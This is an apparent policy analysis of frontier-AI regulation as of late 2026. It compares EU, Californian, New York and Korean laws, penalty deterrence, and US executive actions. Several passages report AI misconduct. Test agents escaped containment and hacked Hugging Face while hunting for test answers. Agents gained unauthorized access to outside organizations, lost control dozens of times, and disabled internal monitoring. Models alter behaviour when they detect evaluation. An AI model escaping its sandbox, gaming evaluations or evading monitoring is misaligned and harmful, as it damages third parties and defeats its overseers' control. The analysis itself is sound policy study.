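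The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definitions and ten subjects, and no longer bans the release of dangerous models. In some places it requires more than California's law. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months, whereas in California a developer can set any reasonable schedule by giving written notice.

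South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves more to the executive. The statute requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to set up a way of managing them, and to submit the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the ministry can specify further criteria, so officials can change who is covered without a vote in parliament.

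### One developer under four laws

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters (weights) on 50 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Engineers commonly estimate the training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by 6. This gives 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the American ones. The developer plans to offer the model in all four places in early 2027. The table shows its main duties if its 2026 revenue was $2 billion and if it was $200 million.

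| | $2 billion in revenue | $200 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Notify the Commission; document the model; evaluate it and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The same |
| **SB 53** | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a full transparency report; send summaries of internal risks; report critical incidents | Publish a basic transparency report; report critical incidents |
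| **RAISE Act** | As under SB 53, and file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the costs | Publish a basic transparency report; report critical incidents |
| **AI Basic Act** | Assess and reduce risks and submit the results, if the model meets the ministry's other criteria | The same |

In the American states, the drop in revenue frees the developer from nearly all safety requirements. The smaller developer's transparency report must cover only seven items, including a contact address, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The developer does not have to disclose whether the model could help someone make a weapon. It is still barred from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in both state laws apply only to large developers.

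The smaller developer is a realistic case, because investors can pay for training long before customers do. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Some such companies would still count as large, since the test includes affiliates' revenue. A start-up whose revenue grew from $200 million to $2 billion during 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028, however dangerous its model was.

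### Should developers write their own plans?

The approach in SB 53 follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an ethos of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical expertise. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check the claims. If the evidence shows that a practice works, legislators can later require it. Ziosi has also helped to write such rules, as a vice-chair in the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter.

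Anthropic's trouble with its own 2023 thresholds supports the case for flexibility. But requiring companies to follow their own plans also gives them a reason to promise little. Under SB 53, a developer risks a penalty only for breaking specific commitments it has made, so a cautious company lawyer will want to remove commitments that could be hard to keep. If a developer wanted to drop a pledge to pause from its statutory framework, as Anthropic did from its voluntary policy, it would only have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

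New York's demand for detail may help a little, since it would make a vague plan easier to challenge. The EU's approach is better because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their plans say, so a company could fully follow a weak framework and still break the law. However, nobody knows exactly how much mitigation is enough until the Commission or a court decides. Hochul objected to similar uncertainty in the original RAISE Act. That uncertainty seems acceptable for large developers with legal departments and a Code to consult.

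Critics also doubt that the verification will be effective. The Reason Foundation warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, with companies filing them even when nothing has changed. It thinks the summaries will be useful only if the Office of Emergency Services analyses them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but does not clearly require it to use any.

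Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works when a company is hiding something an outsider would understand. It works much less well when a model can detect that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour, because the company may then publish a misleading result in good faith. Rost compared six ways of governing AI but was the only rater, and offers the findings as hypotheses. A government that wrote its own tests could be misled in the same way, so the problem is a stronger argument against relying on any single evaluation than for prescribed rules.

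### Should computing power, revenue or capability trigger a duty?

When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, the law directs it to consider that a developer should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to check it. Computing power does well on all three counts, but it can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with the best American models of the time. By its developer's figures, it used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

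A fixed number also becomes too low over time, because as computing gets cheaper, more models that are nowhere near the frontier pass it. The obvious remedy is to let an agency change the number. LawAI, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), lists the objections: companies could find it harder to plan, agencies could extend their powers beyond what legislators intended, and agency staff might lack the knowledge to choose well. LawAI replies that regular reviews, fixed procedures and consistent timelines would reduce these risks. The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's department can only make recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature is free to ignore them.

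A revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork, and legislators can set it without technical knowledge. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law. Exempting small companies is also harder to justify when the law already has a high computing threshold, because training a model with 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and a company that can pay for that can afford to write a safety plan.

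Capability matches the danger best, but a developer has to test its model before it knows whether the law applies, which gives it a reason not to test thoroughly. Williams and Freund had a similar worry about Anthropic's thresholds. The EU's presumption deals with this fairly well, because the duties apply once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to prove that the model is less capable than others of that scale. The Commission can still add a model below the threshold, like DeepSeek-V3, but it must first notice the model and justify adding it, and by then people may have been using it for months.

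### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

An incident in July 2026 exposed a different gap, this one in California's disclosure rules. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger the rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

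The wording of SB 53 explains how this could happen. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage is unlikely to meet any of these tests.

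On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed a narrow definition of such incidents, covering only model conduct capable of both getting past a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. Crashing a hospital's computers without exposing any data might therefore not count.

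The request seems to have come too late for 2026, since the legislature's session ended ten days later. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to work on.

### Whether federal law should displace state laws

OpenAI presented its request as part of a new position on state laws. *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that without meaningful federal legislation, the company now supports "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules on core safeguards that could later become a national standard. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar change in the company's approach to that law.

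The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The law firm Alston & Bird expected the administration to act within months to prevent a patchwork of state rules. But an executive order cannot override a state statute without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. As of November 2026 California was still implementing SB 53, and there was no federal policy yet. Ziosi and colleagues were offering California's experience as evidence for one.

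SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The state may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. The act preempts newer city and county rules in California on catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

The best argument for a single national law is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and gains nothing from describing it in a different format for each state. New York weakened this argument when it adopted California's definitions, and Ziosi and colleagues report that Illinois has a similar framework. A company can probably use much of the same safety plan in all three states, though New York's fees, filings and deadlines add some work. The argument would be stronger if other states chose different thresholds or incompatible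 tests.

If Congress banned the state laws without imposing duties of its own, American developers would have no general legal duty at home to publish a safety framework or follow it. A federal law with duties at least as strong would protect the public at least as well, and would also cover developers with no connection to California or New York. Amodei's proposal would go further than either state's law, since neither lets an official block a model because it is too dangerous.

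## How breaches of binding rules are found and punished

Under the EU AI Act, officials can order a company to take a dangerous model off the market, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act allows. Only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and its AI Office handles daily enforcement. In California and New York, the attorney general has to sue and convince a judge to impose a penalty.

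### From a letter to a fine in the European Union

AI Office staff hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when the talks are not sufficient.

Outsiders can also alert the Office to a possible breach. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the provider, and may notice gaps the public cannot see because it holds some of the provider's documentation. National regulators can ask the Commission to step in when they lack information about the model inside a product they are investigating. A panel of independent scientists can issue an alert about a risky model if a majority of its members agree, and the Office then has two weeks to decide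 whether to use its powers. The Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu, says these outsiders may prove important because the Commission has promised "increased trust" to companies that sign the Code of Practice and will mainly check whether they follow the code.

In August 2026 the Office also opened reporting channels for the public and whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Whistleblowers are probably the best source of information about a breach such as a skipped safety test, which may leave no trace outside the company.

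Suppose a whistleblower tells the Office that a developer released one of the most capable models without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the test records and any other information it needs. The developer must answer, and the information it sends must not be incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

If the developer's answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, for instance through an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model), and the Commission can also ask for source code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that an alert from the scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission has drafted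 a regulation that sets out how it will conduct these evaluations and what rights of defence the developer has.

If the evaluation finds that the model gives useful help with a weapon, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

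The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer before it demands anything. If the developer offers to add a filter against biological requests, for example, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by offering to change its behaviour. A developer could offer something it had already promised at a summit, and the Commission could then enforce it.

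The last step is a fine under Article 101, if the provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3 percent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same maximum fine for a company that fails to answer a request properly, refuses access to its model or ignores an ordered measure. Hiding a test result can therefore lead to as large a fine as never having run the test. Without this rule, a company with something serious to hide might prefer to stay silent and pay a small fine. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel,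 reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can fine a company for a breach without first evaluating the model. But these articles give it no power to search a developer's offices or make employees give interviews, although its officials can make surprise inspections in competition cases. If a developer withholds a document, the Office may need a whistleblower to learn that the document exists.

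The rules also cannot yet be enforced against many older models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the 2025 cut-off, so it got no extra time for that model.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. Some news reports date its first information requests later than 24 August, apparently because the Commission spoke about them more than once. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) reports another Commission statement on 1 September.

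The Commission says it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but it has not named them. Not all of them had to answer the same questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the figure of more than 30 refers to companies that had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received requests about safety and security. The number of companies that had to explain their safety practices is probably much smaller than 30.

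Virkkunen said the safety questions were mainly about how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

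These are sensible questions, but Virkkunen's account does not cover how developers contain a model during testing. That containment failed in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. The Commission's spokesman told AFP that the Commission took the incidents very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but gave no details.

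Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, disagreed that the request was simple. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv. The letters were the first enforcement step, and AFP describes them as a preliminary one that could lead to a formal investigation. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced an investigation, an ordered measure or a fine, and the companies' answers remain confidential.

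The European Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, against X in December 2023, a few months after the duties for large platforms began. The Commission fined X €120 million two years later. Christoph argues that early cases against X and other platforms changed how companies treated the law well before any fine, because they saw that the Commission would use its powers. AI developers may react the same way to the August letters, provided the Commission follows them up.

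The AI Office may struggle to do that with its current staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. That is roughly one person for each company that received a letter, and the largest developers each release several models a year. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can hire outside experts for evaluations, but Christoph warns that few qualified evaluators are independent of the developers.

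### Penalties in California and New York

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting a critical incident, or breaking its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill set these amounts ten times higher. South Korea's fines are far lower, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

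A company with a turnover of $2 billion, as in the previous section's example, could pay a $1 million American penalty out of less than five hours' revenue. Its maximum fine in the EU would be $60 million. It is uncertain how courts in the two states will count violations. If they count each misleading statement or late report separately, the total could be several times the cap. But SB 53 requires only a handful of documents a year, so a company would find it hard to commit hundreds of violations.

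### When a penalty deters

A company gains from complying if

*p* × *F* + *R* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance that an authority punishes the breach, *F* is the fine, *R* is everything else the company expects to lose from the breach, and *B* is what it gains from it. The left-hand side of this condition shows what makes up *s*, the amount a company lost whenever it skipped its tests in the earlier game about testing.

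A hypothetical company has a turnover of $40 billion a year, or about $4.6 billion every six weeks. By skipping required tests, it can release a model six weeks early and raise its sales in those weeks by a tenth, which is worth $0.46 billion. The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, or $1.2 billion. Assuming for now that *R* is zero, the fine deters the company only if the chance of punishment is above roughly 38 percent (0.46 divided by 1.2). The table shows how this threshold changes with other penalties. All the figures are illustrative.

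| Penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1.2 billion, paid at once | Above 38 percent |
| $1.2 billion, paid after two years | Above 46 percent |
| $0.6 billion, paid at once | Above 77 percent |
| $1 million, paid at once | Even certainty is not enough |

The second row assumes that the company could earn 10 percent a year on the money until it has to pay. The last row shows a single violation under SB 53. Even if the company were certain to be penalized, it would pay $1 million and gain $460 million. Complying would be cheaper only if the company expected penalties for more than 460 violations.

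A 38 percent chance of punishment may be hard to reach, because the authority has to discover the breach, prove it and decide to impose a fine. If it discovers half of all breaches and punishes half of those it discovers, *p* is only 25 percent. The Commission also rarely has reason to impose the maximum fine for a first offence. If the expected fine fell below $0.46 billion, or 1.15 percent of this company's turnover, even certain punishment would not be enough by itself to deter the breach.

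All of this assumes that *R* is zero, but in practice it is not. After a breach, the company may face lawsuits from victims, lose customers and staff, and attract closer attention from regulators. With a 10 percent chance of the full EU fine, the expected fine is $0.12 billion, so *R* would have to exceed $0.34 billion. Under SB 53's cap, *R* would have to cover almost all of the $0.46 billion.

In Europe, an order to withdraw the model could cost more than the fine. If the company sold $10 billion of access there each year, every week off the market would cost it about $190 million in sales. After a little more than six weeks, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine, although the company would save some computing costs. The Commission would probably hesitate to withdraw a model that European hospitals and businesses use every day, so a company might discount this threat unless the model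 posed a serious danger.

Damage to a company's reputation is harder to predict, and public criticism did not prevent Anthropic's record stock market listing. Customers may leave a developer whose models break into other companies, but they need an alternative, and Anthropic's disclosure in July suggests that OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. The fear of reputational damage probably deters a company most when its rivals have visibly avoided the same conduct.

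The condition also assumes that a company decides by calculating from all four numbers, which managers do not know. Some will comply because a rule is the law, or because they do not want to explain a breach to a parliamentary committee. Others may underestimate the chance that something goes wrong. OpenAI may never have made such a calculation before the test in July 2026, since it presumably did not expect its models to attack anyone.

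### What happened at Hugging Face

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental ones whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing. They worked as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. California's complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

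No human had told the agents to attack the company. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, data and applications it hosts for customers. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In a report published on 26 August, it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

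The damage was small for an attack by hundreds of agents. But the incident showed that an unreleased model could harm another company without its developer noticing. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The harm came from testing before release, which most promises and laws on frontier AI encourage.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his department was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in the San Francisco Superior Court.

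The central claim in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed some of their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The complaint also describes similar attacks discovered later, including one on foreign government databases that held health information.

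Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an activity that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a large number of people. He argues that the testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

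According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the other incidents were, because an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have opened might count the same as one that broke into a database. Bonta cannot yet determine how serious they were either. He alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

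Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He called OpenAI's response to the incident "extensive and transparent", pointing to its technical reports, an independent report and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

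Anthropic's disclosure supports Pusateri's point about the industry, but that point does not address the more specific allegation that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks. If the court finds that it did, similar problems at other developers may affect what the court orders but would hardly excuse OpenAI. None of this has been proved, and the case had barely begun by early December.

### Why California used general law

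SB 53, which was written for companies like OpenAI, had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Yet the title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute as grounds for the suit. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta can also win without proving such a breach, by showing that OpenAI's practices were unfair or misleading.

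SB 53 alone would have been a weak basis for the case. The attack was probably too small to count as a critical safety incident, so the statute may not have required OpenAI to report it. Bonta could have argued that OpenAI failed to follow its published safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk, but OpenAI's lawyers would have replied that access to five datasets was nowhere near a catastrophe.

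The remedies differ even more. SB 53 provides for a penalty after a violation, whereas Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. A nuisance claim suits this because its main purpose is to end a continuing danger. In an earlier California case, cities and counties used a public nuisance claim to make former sellers of lead paint pay for removing it from old homes, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

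Penalties of $2,500 per violation could add up to much more than SB 53's $1 million, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, there could be hundreds of thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. To match the $0.46 billion gain in the example above, a court would need to find 92,000 violations by each defendant.

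Other states have taken the same route as California. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also relies on a law against unfair practices and on public nuisance, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. General laws like these let a state act against a danger its legislators did not foresee.

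The disadvantage of general law is that developers can learn very little from it in advance. Neither of the statutes on the title page specifies how well a company must isolate a model during a test or how quickly it must notice an escape. A judge with no particular knowledge of AI will have to decide, perhaps years after the event, when developers will be testing quite different models. OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed the problem and that no nuisance remains. The European Commission could order OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards without first persuading a court, although it would need evidence and OpenAI could appeal.

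Bonta's case also draws heavily on what OpenAI has revealed about itself. Boone notes that he cites two of its publications from the autumn, one on agents that disabled monitoring inside the company and one on the growing difficulty of supervising capable models. He would have had less to use if OpenAI had investigated and published less. This could make other companies more cautious about publishing their failures, particularly those that no law requires them to report. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI published too little, since it disclosed only about a third of the 80 incidents it later acknowledged. But OpenAI could acknowledge that many only because it had counted its incidents.

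## When a government asks without a statute: the United States in 2026

Federal officials have no statute like SB 53 to enforce, but in June 2026 they made a developer withdraw two new models from the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaims compulsory licensing of AI models. Over the following months, his administration asked developers to limit releases, restrict who could use new models and report incidents, usually without a law requiring them to agree.

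### The order of 2 June

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself impose new duties on private companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required several agencies to set up a review process for new models within 60 days. The process covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside it.

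The agencies must develop a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model will qualify and has to ask.

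A developer with a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, this early access comes before the public release, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

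Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but agencies keep all their powers under other laws, including export law. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. If a developer completed the review and the government then acted against the same model, the developer could not sue on the ground that officials had ignored the order.

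### Ninety minutes' notice

Those other powers proved important for Anthropic in June 2026. Axios' *Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary to warn that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The next afternoon officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a national security threat without providing details, according to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*.

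The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, but Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the release of Fable, and Daily Sabah's source says that the company completed testing with the government beforehand. It is also unclear what honouring the order would have involved, because the agencies still had seven weeks to design the process. Some of the officials' complaints were about Anthropic's manner, and one source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the matter.

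For its legal authority, Commerce cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

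A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if none of its code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights. The government could reply that a rival can train an imitation of the model on enough answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules make a similar exception for finished software, even though engineers can take that apart and copy it with enough effort. It calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

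An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. On 26 June, before any reported ruling, Commerce exempted selected partners from the restrictions on Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon withdrew the controls on both models in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The courts may therefore never decide whether the letter was lawful.

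### Who decides on a release?

The White House had tried to influence access to Anthropic's models before the order. In April it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to an earlier version of Mythos, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026).

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, while the administration worked on the review process. OpenAI agreed, and first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company objected publicly that such limits keep the best tools from people who need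 them, including those who defend computer systems. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. When reporters described this as the government lifting its restrictions, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Just over a week later, CNBC contradicted the official, citing two people familiar with the matter. It reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organizations that could use their cybersecurity models early, according to Constantin's *The White House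 is now deciding who gets access* (2026). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

The official was probably right about the law, since no statute requires approval for a release. But OpenAI confirmed that it had limited a release at the government's request, and its confirmation is better evidence of how the process worked than the denial or CNBC's anonymous sources. Two weeks before the request, OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its two best models in one afternoon.

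### A framework that only participants may read

The agencies finished the review framework by their deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The staff did not let anyone photograph or scan the document, so companies have had to work partly from memory.

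Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. In Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one source summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several officials take part, and no single office is in charge. The government prefers to receive models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

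The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap if such a model is good at hacking, because its developer cannot withdraw it after release as Anthropic withdrew Fable. The exclusion spares many smaller developers a review, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that did not attend cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, and critics cited by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, warn that the government may be deciding who gets a head start.

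Groups on the left and the right have called for the framework to be published. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages that month, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that they contained very little about the framework. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite an earlier agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

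Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who reviews a model, how long they have, and how a company can object to their conclusion.

### The demand for incident reports

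The framework also had no process for reporting incidents publicly, although it was finished days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar breach the same week.

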